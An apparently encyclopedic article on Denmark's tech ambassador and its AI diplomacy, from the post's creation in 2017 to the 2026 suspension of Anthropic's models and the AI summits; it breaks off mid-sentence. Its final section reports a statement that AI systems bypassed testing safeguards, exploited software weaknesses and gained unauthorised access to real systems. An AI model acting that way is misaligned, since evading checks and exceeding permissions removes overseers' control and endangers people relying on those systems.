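# Denmark's tech ambassador and its diplomacy on artificial intelligence

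## Setting up the post: reasons, mandate, offices and holders

Denmark's tech ambassador represents the Danish government to the global technology industry and in international talks on technology, including artificial intelligence. Denmark created the post in 2017 and was the first country to have one. The post is part of a wider policy called TechPlomacy, short for technological diplomacy, under which Denmark treats technology and the companies that make it as a subject of foreign and security policy. The ambassador heads the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, a foreign ministry unit that works from Copenhagen and Silicon Valley. Several other countries have since appointed tech or cyber envoys.

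An ordinary ambassador speaks for one government to another, reports home on what the host country is doing, and raises complaints when something goes wrong. The tech ambassador does much the same work in dealing with companies such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and Meta (Facebook's parent company). Most of the choices Denmark made in building the post follow from the fact that these companies are not states.

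### The argument of 2017

According to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *digital ambassador*, then foreign minister Anders Samuelsen announced the plan at a Copenhagen conference on the future of diplomacy, a few days before the US Senate confirmed Rex Tillerson as secretary of state. His main argument was that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", as reported in The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017).

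Samuelsen explained his reasons at greater length in an article for HuffPost. He wrote that Denmark could not make its technology policy "in a black box" at home, and that it also had something to offer, since the European Commission's 2016 index of digital economies ranked it first. He admitted that too many Danish companies had not digitised, that the workforce needed more IT specialists, and that the country ran a deficit in online trade. Several of the world's biggest IT companies had recently decided to build facilities in Denmark, which had until then treated such projects as a matter of export and investment policy. Samuelsen wanted to involve the whole foreign service, with embassies sending home what they learned for use in fields such as healthcare, energy and cyber security.

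Casper Klynge, the first ambassador, and his co-authors later called this problem a "diplomatic deficit" in *Diplomacy in the Digital Age* (Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard, 2020). They wrote that new technologies move so fast, and the multinational companies behind them have so much influence, that existing diplomatic services and government structures struggle to keep up.

Samuelsen supported the comparison of companies with countries by noting that some companies had market values above the GDP of most nations. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World* (2024), the strategy that still set the office's priorities in mid-2026, lists Microsoft's market value as $3,037 billion on 29 February 2024. Denmark's GDP, the value of what the country produces in a year, was roughly $400 billion in 2023. By these figures, Microsoft seems to be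 about 7.6 times the size of Denmark.

Denmark is clearly a larger economy than Microsoft by yearly output, even though the company's market value was 7.6 times Danish GDP. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. It is the price, on one day, of a claim on all the profits that investors expect the company to make in future, whereas GDP measures a single year's output. The 7.6 is therefore the number of years Denmark would need to buy Microsoft at that day's price if it spent its entire output on nothing else. It is fairer to compare GDP with Microsoft's yearly sales, which were about $245 billion in its financial year to June 2024, or some 60 per cent of Danish GDP. Even that overstates Microsoft's relative size, because sales include the cost of whatever it bought from other firms, while GDP counts only the value added.

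Samuelsen's claim was about companies' effect, though, and it can hold without the arithmetic. The stronger evidence for it is the kind of decision that some companies now make. In its 2024 strategy, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions a private business owner deciding whether the Ukrainian military will have internet access on the front line. Few governments have that sort of influence over a war, and share prices would not reveal it. The ministry also maintains in the strategy that setting the rules for technology remains a political responsibility, so it argues for talking to companies as powers but not for treating them as sovereign.

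### What the title does and does not confer

"Ambassador" is a term from international law. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, two states open relations by mutual consent. The sending state asks the receiving state to accept its proposed head of mission. Once that person is in place, the receiving state must give them immunity and let them communicate freely with their government.

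The appointment does not bind any company. Google, for example, does not accredit the Danish ambassador, cannot expel them and has no duty under diplomatic law to receive them. Any privileges Danish officials have in California come from the United States, as they do for officials of other foreign governments. The ambassador also has no power to fine companies, inspect them or order them to hand over documents.

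The post retains only an ambassador's rank and the right to speak for a government. Klynge told the Internet Health Report that the mission was "an embassy startup" and that the two sides lacked a common understanding of what an embassy was about. In Mountain View Voice's *Denmark’s ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018), he answered people who found the idea odd by arguing that nobody questions the need for an embassy to the United States, so they shouldn't question one to an industry that may have more influence than many countries. That is a decent argument for seeking contact, but it gives the companies no reason to respond, and some were slow to do so.

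### Who is responsible for what

The ambassador talks with tech companies, while the binding rules come mostly from the European Union. The clearest official statement of this is a reply to a question in the Danish parliament. In December 2023 Zenia Stampe, a Social Liberal member, asked for the status of the ambassador's work on getting the tech giants to meet their responsibilities to society and operate on fair terms in Denmark. Løkke Rasmussen (2023), in *URU alm. del*, replied as foreign minister that the ambassador regularly meets representatives of the large companies, presents Danish views, raises specific Danish cases and makes Denmark's expectations clear. He described this work as an extension of the EU's large ongoing legislative effort, in which Denmark takes an active part as a member state. He listed these activities but named no company that had changed anything as a result.

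Another department, the digital affairs ministry, handles domestic digital policy. Its draft budget for 2026 has separate lines for a task force on artificial intelligence and a centre for social media, tech and democracy (Folketinget, *Skriftlig præsentation af FFL26 for § 25. Digitaliseringsministeriet*, 2025). The ministry got a new minister when Denmark formed a new government in June 2026 (Computerworld, *Hun er Danmarks nye digitaliseringsminister*, 2026).

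The foreign ministry's role is to be the government's liaison to the global technology industry and to bring the foreign and security aspects of new technology into Danish policy. So when the ambassador presses a platform on, say, protecting children online, other ministries have usually helped form the position, and any legal threat behind it rests mostly on European law.

### Mandate, staff and offices

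The Danish government first set out the purpose of TechPlomacy in its foreign and security policy strategy for 2017–18. The mandate was very wide. According to *The TechPlomacy Approach*, by the Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador, it covers cyber security, development aid, export and investment promotion, and a range of domestic policy fields, both in Denmark's relations with individual countries and in the EU and other international bodies.

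The office divides its work into two parts. Like an embassy, it takes concerns and questions from Danish authorities to the companies. It also tries to influence international discussion of technology policy, through alliances with other governments and through the multi-stakeholder model, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside states. Both parts involve reporting back to Denmark. Danish authorities might want to know what to expect of driverless cars in the coming years, or how the gene-editing method CRISPR will change healthcare, and the office replies by diplomatic cable or, less traditionally, by video and social media.

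The Techplomacy unit's place in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs fits the claim that technology is a security matter. On its organisation chart of 21 August 2026, the ministry put the unit under the state secretary for foreign policy, next to the units for security policy and economic security. Export promotion and the agency that seeks foreign investors come under the state secretary for trade.

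The office's budget and staff size are less clear. Samuelsen promised resources at headquarters and abroad, and insisted that the initiative was "not symbolic", but he gave no sum. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, its 2026 account of the office, describes a team of career diplomats, technology specialists, security professionals and policy experts, but gives no headcount or budget. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the office is large for its task or very small, or weigh its results against its cost. The office was still hiring in 2026, when the ministry's *Job Opening* (2026) invited applications for a TechPlomacy adviser by 14 September and required a clean criminal record and Danish security clearance.

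The office started with locations in Palo Alto, Copenhagen and Beijing. A reporter from Mountain View Voice visited the Palo Alto office, which was in a plain complex above the Oregon Expressway. The Copenhagen office was in the foreign ministry. *What is TechPlomacy?*, published by the Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador, listed Beijing's time zone as one of three in which the office had a physical presence. Martin Rune Hoxer, who ran Denmark's innovation centre in Shanghai, told the Australian outlet FST Government in 2021 that the ambassador had representatives inside the Danish embassy in Beijing. He said the mandate in China was to open a dialogue with big technology companies and with governments, as it was in the United States and Europe.

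By 2026 the ministry listed only Silicon Valley and Copenhagen. The change probably came between 2021 and the end of 2022, because the office's description of itself with two time zones instead of three includes a photograph of Jeppe Kofod as foreign minister, a job he left in December 2022. This dating is uncertain because the office did not update all its pages at the same time. In October 2024 the *Team* page of the Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador still included Beijing among the time zones, though it placed team members only in California and Copenhagen.

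The ministry gave no explanation with any of these texts. Pandemic travel restrictions and cooler relations between Europe and China are both plausible causes, and the 2024 strategy relies heavily on NATO and "like-minded" countries, but these causes are inferred. The office has a global mandate but no longer lists a base in China, home to Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. In 2017 Samuelsen had named Alibaba among the companies Denmark needed to know.

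### The priorities since 2024

Denmark's first strategy for tech diplomacy dates from 2021 and had three themes, which a news report carried by Nordot gives as the social responsibility of tech companies, democracy, and the security of Danish citizens. The strategy of May 2024 replaced them with four priorities, meant to run until 2026:

- Geopolitical engagement with the tech industry. This means direct talks with companies, support for Europe as a technological leader, and the promotion of Danish strengths abroad.
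- Responsible governance for new and critical technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence and quantum technology (computers, sensors and communications that exploit quantum physics), with an early watch on whatever comes next.
- Security policy cooperation on technology, through NATO, the EU and the cybersecurity industry.
- Global norms and partnerships, which takes in digital rights, common standards, a stronger EU voice and cooperation with other countries' tech diplomats.

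The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs also promised to recruit experts from research and industry, saying that diplomats alone did not know enough. By 2026 it had narrowed the wording of the second priority to "Responsible Governance for AI and Quantum" in its *Current priorities*, although the strategy had also named biotechnology, microchips and space technology as fields to follow.

The first priority contains some tension. The ministry wants companies to accept more responsibility for disinformation, privacy and the safety of children, but it also wants to attract foreign investment and have Denmark known as a good place for technology. Both aims often involve the same large companies. The strategy calls for a dialogue that is "critical and constructive", and leaves the ambassador to decide how critical to be.

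### The holders

Samuelsen chose a career diplomat, Casper Klynge, as the first ambassador. The ministry named him on 26 May 2017, when he was ambassador to Indonesia. He had led a crisis management mission in Kosovo for two years and, according to Adam Satariano of The New York Times, had spent 18 months on reconstruction in Afghanistan. Choosing someone like him made sense because the post had no precedent, the companies did not know what to make of it, and a person who had already represented Denmark in difficult places could show that it was real diplomacy. Klynge called the job "diplomacy at its core" and also a foreign policy experiment, and his adviser David Tarp said it was up to the team to prove that the concept worked. Klynge had no doubt that the post was needed. He said in SBS's *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley* (2017) that the top firms of Silicon Valley carry more weight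 on the global stage than many countries.

Klynge left at the end of February 2020 for Microsoft, one of the companies he had been ambassador to. According to his OECD biography, *Casper Klynge*, he became Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs, in charge of the company's dealings with EU institutions, NATO and European governments. He later moved to the Danish Chamber of Commerce.

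The obvious objection to Klynge's move to Microsoft is that a diplomat takes with him knowledge of how a government prepares its positions on an industry, and that the prospect of such a job could soften an ambassador while still in post. In 2018 Klynge had singled out Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to whom he later reported, as an accessible executive willing to work on the industry's problems in public. This is not evidence of anything improper, and Klynge said other companies had been much harder to reach. In Microsoft's *New crew almost same mission* (2020), he described the move as continuity, writing that he had helped governments understand the industry and was now helping Microsoft "understand and support European priorities". Because he wrote it on his new employer's blog, the piece is good evidence of how he saw the move but rather weak evidence on whether the objection is justified.

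The post then stood empty for about seven months. The Copenhagen Post reported on 24 August 2020 that Anne Marie Engtoft, also known as Engtoft Larsen and later Engtoft Meldgaard, would take over (Wenande, 2020, *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*). She was in place by October. At 33 she was the youngest ambassador in Danish history, and she did not come from the diplomatic service. She had spent three years at the World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation that hosts the Davos meetings, where she worked on bringing technology companies, governments and civil society together. Before that she had advised politicians in the Danish parliament and co-founded a centre for student entrepreneurs.

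Kofod, the foreign minister who appointed her, said that Denmark needed a new strategy. An outsider with her background suited a relaunch, because by 2020 the title was no longer novel and the office lacked easy contact with the industry and the groups around it. Such a candidate does not have long experience of how a foreign ministry works, but the career diplomats on her staff could supply it. One of them, Ditte Bjerregaard, also stood in for her for a time as acting tech ambassador. She had been deputy for two years, according to IDSF's *Ditte Bjerregaard*. A profile on the OECD's site for AI policy, also titled *Ditte Bjerregaard*, still listed her as acting tech ambassador in May 2025.

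Engtoft Meldgaard appears to have left in August 2026. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' chart of 5 August listed her as head of Techplomacy, but its chart of 21 August lists Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head. An acting head alone would not prove a departure, as Bjerregaard's spell shows, but the heading of the World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Meldgaard* now gives Engtoft Meldgaard's job as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish quantum technology company. The biography under that heading is evidently old, since it still describes her as ambassador and mentions an office in Beijing. The pages that contradict the heading are also weak evidence. The ministry's *Meet the Ambassador* listed her in the post in July, before the chart changed, and V2 Security's *Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard*, which used the old title in September, is a conference speaker biography.

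Henneberg is a career diplomat who has served at Denmark's representation to the EU and led the ministry's International Quantum Hub, according to V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*. The August chart lists her as head of the unit but not as ambassador, and a job notice from the same month names Marie Dørup Olesen as deputy tech ambassador. If the World Economic Forum's heading is right, both of Denmark's permanent appointees to the post moved from it to technology companies, and the second joined a company working on one of the two technologies that her own strategy had put first.

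## Dealing with technology and AI companies

Much of the work follows the same routine under every ambassador. A Danish authority brings the office a concern about a company. The office finds someone in the company who can act on it and puts the Danish case to that person. It then reports the answer to Copenhagen in a diplomatic cable, a written report for use inside government. Ministries can use the cable to shape their own policy or Denmark's positions in the EU.

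### The cases on record

Only a handful of such cases are public. *KPI 3*, part of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's results for 2021–2023, describes three, and the clearest involves TikTok. Footage of a Danish football star's heart attack was going viral, helped by TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The office doesn't name the player or give a date, but it almost certainly means Christian Eriksen, who collapsed during a European Championship match in Copenhagen on 12 June 2021. "Danish stakeholders", which could mean an authority, the football association or the family, raised the concern. The office immediately put them in touch with TikTok so that the company would limit how many people saw the clip.

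The office counts this as a change in TikTok's conduct. That may well be right, but the office does not say how quickly the clip stopped spreading, and TikTok had its own reasons to act, since few platforms want to be known for such footage. The office helped by making an introduction when a complaint through the ordinary channels would probably have taken too long.

The influence of a case like this on policy is harder to trace. In *KPI 2*, the office reports that it contributed "insights and perspectives" to the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers how platforms handle content, and its Digital Markets Act, which covers the market power of the largest platforms. The Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems. Experience from cases like the TikTok one would have been useful to the people drafting that law, but the office does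 not link the case to it.

The other two cases involve Google and Apple. The office worked with Google to make Greenlandic and Faroese standard languages in the Google Play Store, which helps local developers. It also helped speed up Apple's approval of CoronaPas, the Danish government's pandemic app. Apple would presumably have approved a government health app eventually, so Denmark mainly gained time. The Google case is the clearest example of a company doing something it had not done before.

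The office had set a target of at least five concrete changes in conduct, and it lists three. All three cost the companies fairly little, and none changed how a company makes its money, which is what the harder disagreements over privacy and disinformation are about.

No AI developer appears among the cases, and the rest of the public record contains plans for contact with such companies but no results. In April 2023, Engtoft Meldgaard said in *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador* (Hendrix, 2023) that Denmark's digital minister would visit Silicon Valley in about a month to tell the companies developing new AI models what a Danish politician expected of them. No commitment by an AI developer to Denmark appears to have followed. A year later, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised dialogue with the leading AI companies on norms, rules and standards, and said it would recruit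 an AI specialist. Neither the office nor OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Nvidia has since made public any change by these companies at the office's request.

### What the staff follow in 2026

The best guide to the office's current work is its August 2026 job notice, *Tech Advisor for the Office of Denmark’s Tech Ambassador in Silicon Valley*. The new adviser will cover online platforms and "hyperscalers", the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run enormous cloud computing networks. The office wants the adviser to focus particularly on online safety, AI, data centres, Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run its digital systems on its own terms. Data centres matter to digital sovereignty because AI models run in them, and a government that relies on someone else's data centre risks having its services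 switched off.

The office lists six duties for the adviser, four of which involve watching and reporting: writing analyses and cables, monitoring the companies, following American and European regulation, and assessing the implications for national security. The other two are building relationships with companies and experts and helping with visits by Danish ministers and senior officials. None of the duties involves raising cases with companies or getting them to change their conduct. Senior diplomats may handle those conversations themselves, and one vacancy is limited evidence about a whole office. Still, the notice suggests that by 2026 Denmark valued its staff in Palo Alto at least as much for gathering information as for winning concessions from companies.

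The adviser needs at least three years' relevant experience. The contract runs for two years, a short time for work that depends on personal contacts, though it may be extended. Danish or another Scandinavian language is desirable but not required, so the office can hire from the local industry and policy world.

### Companies that did not want an embassy

The tech ambassador's main failure in the early years was a lack of access to the technology companies. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), a research institute in Copenhagen, gave the harshest account of this in *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, a policy brief written after the 2021 strategy came out. DIIS agreed with the reasoning behind the post, that the technology giants had gathered enough power to be treated as "quasi-states". But it said the companies "did not want to engage in diplomatic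 relations" and the ambassador could not reach their leaders. DIIS judged that this had damaged Denmark's ambitions, which it also thought were far too broad for a foreign service of Denmark's reach.

DIIS gives no count of refused meetings and names no company, so its finding is hard to check. Klynge's remark that other companies were much harder to reach than Microsoft is consistent with the finding, but milder. He also described a more modest role for the office, telling Bitdefender, a cybersecurity company, that it wanted to become "a very traditional embassy" where Danish citizens could get answers to questions about data protection and online regulation. For that, the office needs helpful contacts lower down in companies, but not access to chief executives. The same seems true of the three cases of 2021–2023, since top executives at Google and Apple do not normally handle language settings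 or app approvals.

DIIS advised Denmark to stop relying on conversations with Silicon Valley's leaders and to concentrate on one subject, the inequalities that technology makes worse. Its examples included facial recognition that fails people of colour more often, software that marks down women's job applications, and automated welfare systems that penalise poor parents. DIIS wanted the ambassador to draw on Denmark's experience of fighting inequality through development aid, and on partners in the EU and the UN. It also proposed that Denmark fund researchers and investigative journalists to document the harm. This is probably its strongest suggestion, because it doesn't depend on companies agreeing to meet, and the findings would be useful to anyone negotiating rules.

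The foreign ministry followed only part of DIIS's advice. DIIS had warned against mixing political criticism with export promotion and had called cyber security a field beyond Denmark's influence. The ministry's 2024 strategy kept the export work and made security cooperation one of its four priorities. The ministry did agree with DIIS about partners, though it may have reached that view on its own.

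### Going in a group

Denmark has about six million people, and a global company can ignore a market of that size without much loss. Since 2019 Denmark has therefore also met the companies alongside other countries, at the yearly Cyber and Tech Retreat it runs with Australia. According to *Cyber and Tech Retreat*, published by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, senior officials from more than 20 countries attended the first retreat in San Francisco and the Bay Area in April 2019. They spoke directly with executives of the major technology companies, with specialised cyber firms and with academics about new technology, the companies' responsibility to society and gaps in regulation.

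This appeals to companies because one visit replaces 20 separate ones. For Denmark, it partly solves the problem that DIIS described, since an executive with no time for the Danish ambassador may spend an afternoon with two dozen governments. In 2022 Denmark and Australia turned the group into a formal network of cyber and tech ambassadors, according to the office's *KPI 10*. In DFAT's *Cyber and Tech Retreat Remarks* (2023), Australia's minister thanked the Danish team for an "immense amount of work" on that year's meeting. By 2026 the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs put attendance at more than 30 countries.

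The growth is an achievement for a small foreign service, and it partly reflects how many governments had decided they needed such diplomats. Diplo (2023), an organisation that trains diplomats, found in its report on the Bay Area that "tech diplomacy" still had no established definition. Officials there had used the term for their own dealings with the companies since Denmark appointed its tech ambassador in 2017, in effect adopting Denmark's name for the work.

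The office claims that the Retreat has strengthened dialogue and, in its *KPI 18*, that it has given cyber security a higher place in the discussions. The office does not report any commitment that a company made there. The Retreat is also a poor place to raise an issue such as Greenlandic in an app store, because a group of 30 has to settle on subjects that interest all of its members.

### Leaving compulsion to the EU

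Denmark relies on European law for anything that a company does not want to do. Jovan Kurbalija, who heads Diplo, said in comments carried by Nordot that "Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with the tech companies" and that this is the EU's responsibility. He made an exception for cyber security, where he thought member states could still make their own laws. That exception is narrower than it sounds, because although the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, the EU has passed laws on cyber security too.

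The ambassador can request meetings with technology companies but has far less power over them than the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover under the Digital Services Act.

Engtoft Meldgaard told Tech Policy Press that governments had finally begun to regulate technology companies but would not have perfect regulation immediately. Until then, she said, a diplomat could tell the companies what mattered to Denmark. She also thought Denmark could expect more of them than the law required. The Danish government set out its wider expectations in a white paper. *Other work*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, describes the white paper as a plan for "a more responsible and just society with big tech".

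The weakness of this arrangement is that companies have no reason to meet expectations beyond the law except goodwill or fear of a stricter law later. But laws take years, and a clip spreading on a Saturday evening needs a quicker response. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and it did not fully apply until February 2024.

### What the ambassador asked of AI companies

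The same 2023 interview by Hendrix contains Engtoft Meldgaard's fullest public statement of what she wanted from AI. ChatGPT was then a few months old, and the EU was still negotiating its AI law. She thought it was "a good time now to slow down a little bit", because 27 governments need time to consult their citizens and should not write such a law in weeks. She thought a company could go ahead and use GPT-4 to save energy in a warehouse, but for welfare benefits and court decisions she wanted a human to review what the system had decided and an explanation of how it had reached that decision.

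She also made a more technical request, for AI services that require less information about their users. For instance, a website that has to keep out children needs only confirmation that a visitor is over 18, and a digital identity could provide that without revealing the visitor's name, location or purchases. She said she was urging the industry to invest in such systems while new products were still being designed. She saw some progress, and cited Apple as a company that had found privacy good for business. Apple is an easy case, however, because it earns most of its money from selling devices. She admitted that other companies' business models still depended on detailed personal data.

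She was most specific about small languages. A language model learns from text, and there is far less Danish text than English. She did not expect many others to supply it, so Denmark was publishing Danish data sets for training AI on a public website. The problem is much worse for Greenlandic. She put the number of Greenlanders at about 35,000. The population is nearer 57,000, but even that is too small to be of commercial interest to a global company. She therefore appealed to the companies' responsibility rather than to profit, and wanted them to employ content moderators who understand Danish and other small languages. She also said that indigenous communities should be paid when they provide their language as training data.

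Denmark's talks with technology companies are most clearly linked to an outcome in language support, where Google added Greenlandic and Faroese to its app store. But a language option in an app store is much less than a language model that writes good Greenlandic, and no developer is on record as having promised Denmark such a model.

Throughout the interview she took care not to sound hostile to the United States. She said that Europe regulates every other industry and that regulating this one was "not an anti-American tech agenda". American products, she said, had brought great value but also had downsides. In its 2024 strategy the ministry kept the friendly tone but expressed more open concern about Europe's position. It wanted Europe to be a player in technology, "not merely a playing field", and promised a forum where European governments and leading European technology companies could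 discuss how to achieve this.

The evidence for a change after that is indirect. By August 2026 the office was asking its next adviser to watch Europe's "technological dependencies", so it was concerned with where technology comes from as well as how companies behave. President Trump's demands for Greenland, which had strained relations between Copenhagen and Washington since early 2025, are an obvious part of the background, although the office does not mention them. A more immediate reason came in June 2026.

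### The June 2026 restriction

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had shown its Mythos model in April. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, which makes it valuable to defenders but dangerous in the hands of attackers. Anthropic at first let only selected organisations use it, and European governments wanted to be among them. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on 28 May that European Commission officials were about to visit the company in San Francisco. By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. But according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic still held that it needed clearance from the US government before giving foreign governments access, and the US government had already blocked some of its earlier attempts.

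On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Mythos 5 for vetted organisations and Fable 5 for the general public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not check the nationality of users on shared cloud systems, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

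The government said it was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with misuse. Anthropic obeyed but disagreed, saying the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

Jan Damsgaard, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told Computerworld that AI was a geopolitical game piece that Denmark did not own, and that the illusion of it as a product Denmark bought had ended (*Det kommer USA's pludselige forbud mod udlændinges brug af AI-model til at betyde*, 2026).

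The Commission and the larger countries negotiated for Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, raised the ban with the Trump administration and also spoke to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. At the G7 summit in France, President Macron led talks on letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced models and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

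There is no public sign that the Danish tech ambassador took part in the trusted-partner talks. Computerworld's *Efter forbud mod Mythos 5 og Fable 5* (2026) covered the talks for Danish readers and mentioned no Danish role. Diplomatic cables are not public, so the office may have reported home or made quiet enquiries. Any Danish influence on the negotiations probably came through the EU.

The US government ended the restriction in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a settlement in which Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release, so they could test them for weaknesses,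 and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Bove reports no similar promise to the EU. European pressure may have helped, but neither Anthropic nor the US commerce secretary gave it as a reason.

It would be unfair to blame the Danish office for failing where Britain and the Commission had also made no progress for two weeks. The episode raises more doubt about the idea behind the post, that technology companies matter as much as countries. In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the most valuable of these companies, switched off its best products worldwide within hours of a letter from the US government. It had earlier shown some independence by reportedly refusing to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But once the order was legally binding, the people to persuade were in Washington, where Denmark already had a conventional embassy.

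## Taking a position at the AI summits

In one page of its 2024 strategy, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out its aims for international talks on AI. It called for action on "both the short- and long-term systemic risks" of AI, and for incentives to use the technology in ways that benefit society. It planned to do much of this work in international forums and through the EU. It also wanted other countries to know more about how Denmark uses AI in health, welfare, climate policy and democracy.

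The ministry did not define "systemic risks". Its examples are cyber security and the difficulty of telling true from false online. It did not mention developers losing control of a system, or AI helping someone to make a biological weapon, although such worries had led Britain to hold the first AI summit six months earlier. The strategy therefore leaves it unclear how seriously Danish diplomats took these dangers in 2024. The ministry named many of the forums in which it meant to work, including the G20, NATO and the UN Human Rights Council, but left out the AI summits, even though one took place in Seoul that same month.

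The ministry promised to recruit an AI specialist with deep technical understanding, but it does not appear to have announced an appointment. It may have made one quietly, since ministries rarely publicise the hiring of an adviser. The tech ambassador's office advertised for an adviser in August 2026, but that job was broader. A specialist would be useful at the summits, where governments have argued over such matters as how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. A small country without one has to rely on the judgement of larger countries or AI companies.

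### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to support an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI. They also agreed to develop domestic policies that reflect the risks, though each country remained free to choose its own rules.

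Denmark is not on the official list of those present, which has 28 countries and the EU, so it had no delegation of its own and did not endorse the text. Its absence is weak evidence of what the Danish government thought, because Britain chose the guests and invited few of them from Europe. Only six of the EU's 27 members are on the list (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain), and no Nordic country is.

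The lack of an invitation does not fully explain why Denmark did not join the declaration. New Zealand was not at Bletchley Park either, but it joined in October 2024. Denmark still had not joined when the British government updated the declaration's web page in February 2025. Joining would have required almost nothing of Denmark. The Danish government may have thought the EU's signature was enough, or it may not have considered joining.

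At the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Denmark signed neither this statement nor the shorter declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU. According to TVC News, governments and AI companies put off defining the thresholds until the next summit, in Paris.

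### Paris

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 did not settle the thresholds. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the meeting as a marked shift from safety towards getting AI into use. The final statement called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and for making it sustainable "for people and the planet" (DW, 2025), but it contained few government commitments that anyone could check afterwards.

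The French presidency lists Denmark among the signatories, but it names only countries, so the list does not show who spoke for Denmark. The nearest thing to a Danish position on the summit is a joint statement that Denmark and 11 other governments issued beforehand. In Government.se's *Global Partnership calls for gender to be an integral part* (2025), they stressed the need to address human rights and gender equality in AI. The 12 governments belong to a partnership against gender-based harassment and abuse online, which Denmark had already worked on through its Tech for Democracy initiative. Their concern was quite different from the severe risks that had dominated discussion at Bletchley Park.

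Denmark also had a say in whether the EU signed. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note dated 4 February, asked the member states' ambassadors in Brussels to approve the statement as a "non-binding instrument". They voted in writing. The vote opened on 5 February and, after two extensions, closed the next day with every delegation in favour, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025).

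So when the EU signs such a text, Denmark may well have agreed to it. The vote does not show whether Denmark pushed for the text, had reservations about it or saw no reason to object. It also covered only the Paris statement, and the EU could have decided on its earlier signatures through a different procedure.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He wanted pro-growth policies to come before safety. The British government, quoted by TVC News, said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

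Given its own emphasis on security, Denmark might well have shared the British objection and still signed, as a government can sign a non-binding declaration that it thinks is too weak. Signing created no legal duty and left Denmark free to ask for more later, whereas refusing would have separated it from the EU, with which it had voted a few days before. Its signature in Paris therefore suggests little more than that it had no strong objection. The two refusals are more informative, because both governments accepted some embarrassment and had to give reasons.

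### New Delhi and the record so far

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The focus shifted again, this time to widening access to AI and using it for development, through voluntary cooperation. Whether Denmark took part or signed the declaration is unconfirmed.

| Summit | Main subject of the text | Denmark | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most advanced AI | Not present, did not sign | Signed |
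| Seoul, May 2024 | Thresholds for severe risk | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and development | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The guest lists explain the pattern in the table better than any Danish preference for general texts about beneficial AI over texts about danger. Britain and South Korea worked with small groups, while France opened its statement to dozens of countries and most of Europe signed it. Events later in 2026 also suggest that Denmark was not avoiding the subject of severe risk.

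### The September call

On 21 September 2026 Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen signed a short joint statement that appears to be the clearest warning about advanced AI from a Danish minister in 2025 or 2026. The statement, published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), says that "frontier" models, the most capable in existence, pose serious risks to safety and security if they are not managed properly. It also says that AI systems had recently bypassed the safeguards used in testing, exploited weaknesses in software and gained access to real-world systems without permission.

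They made three demands:

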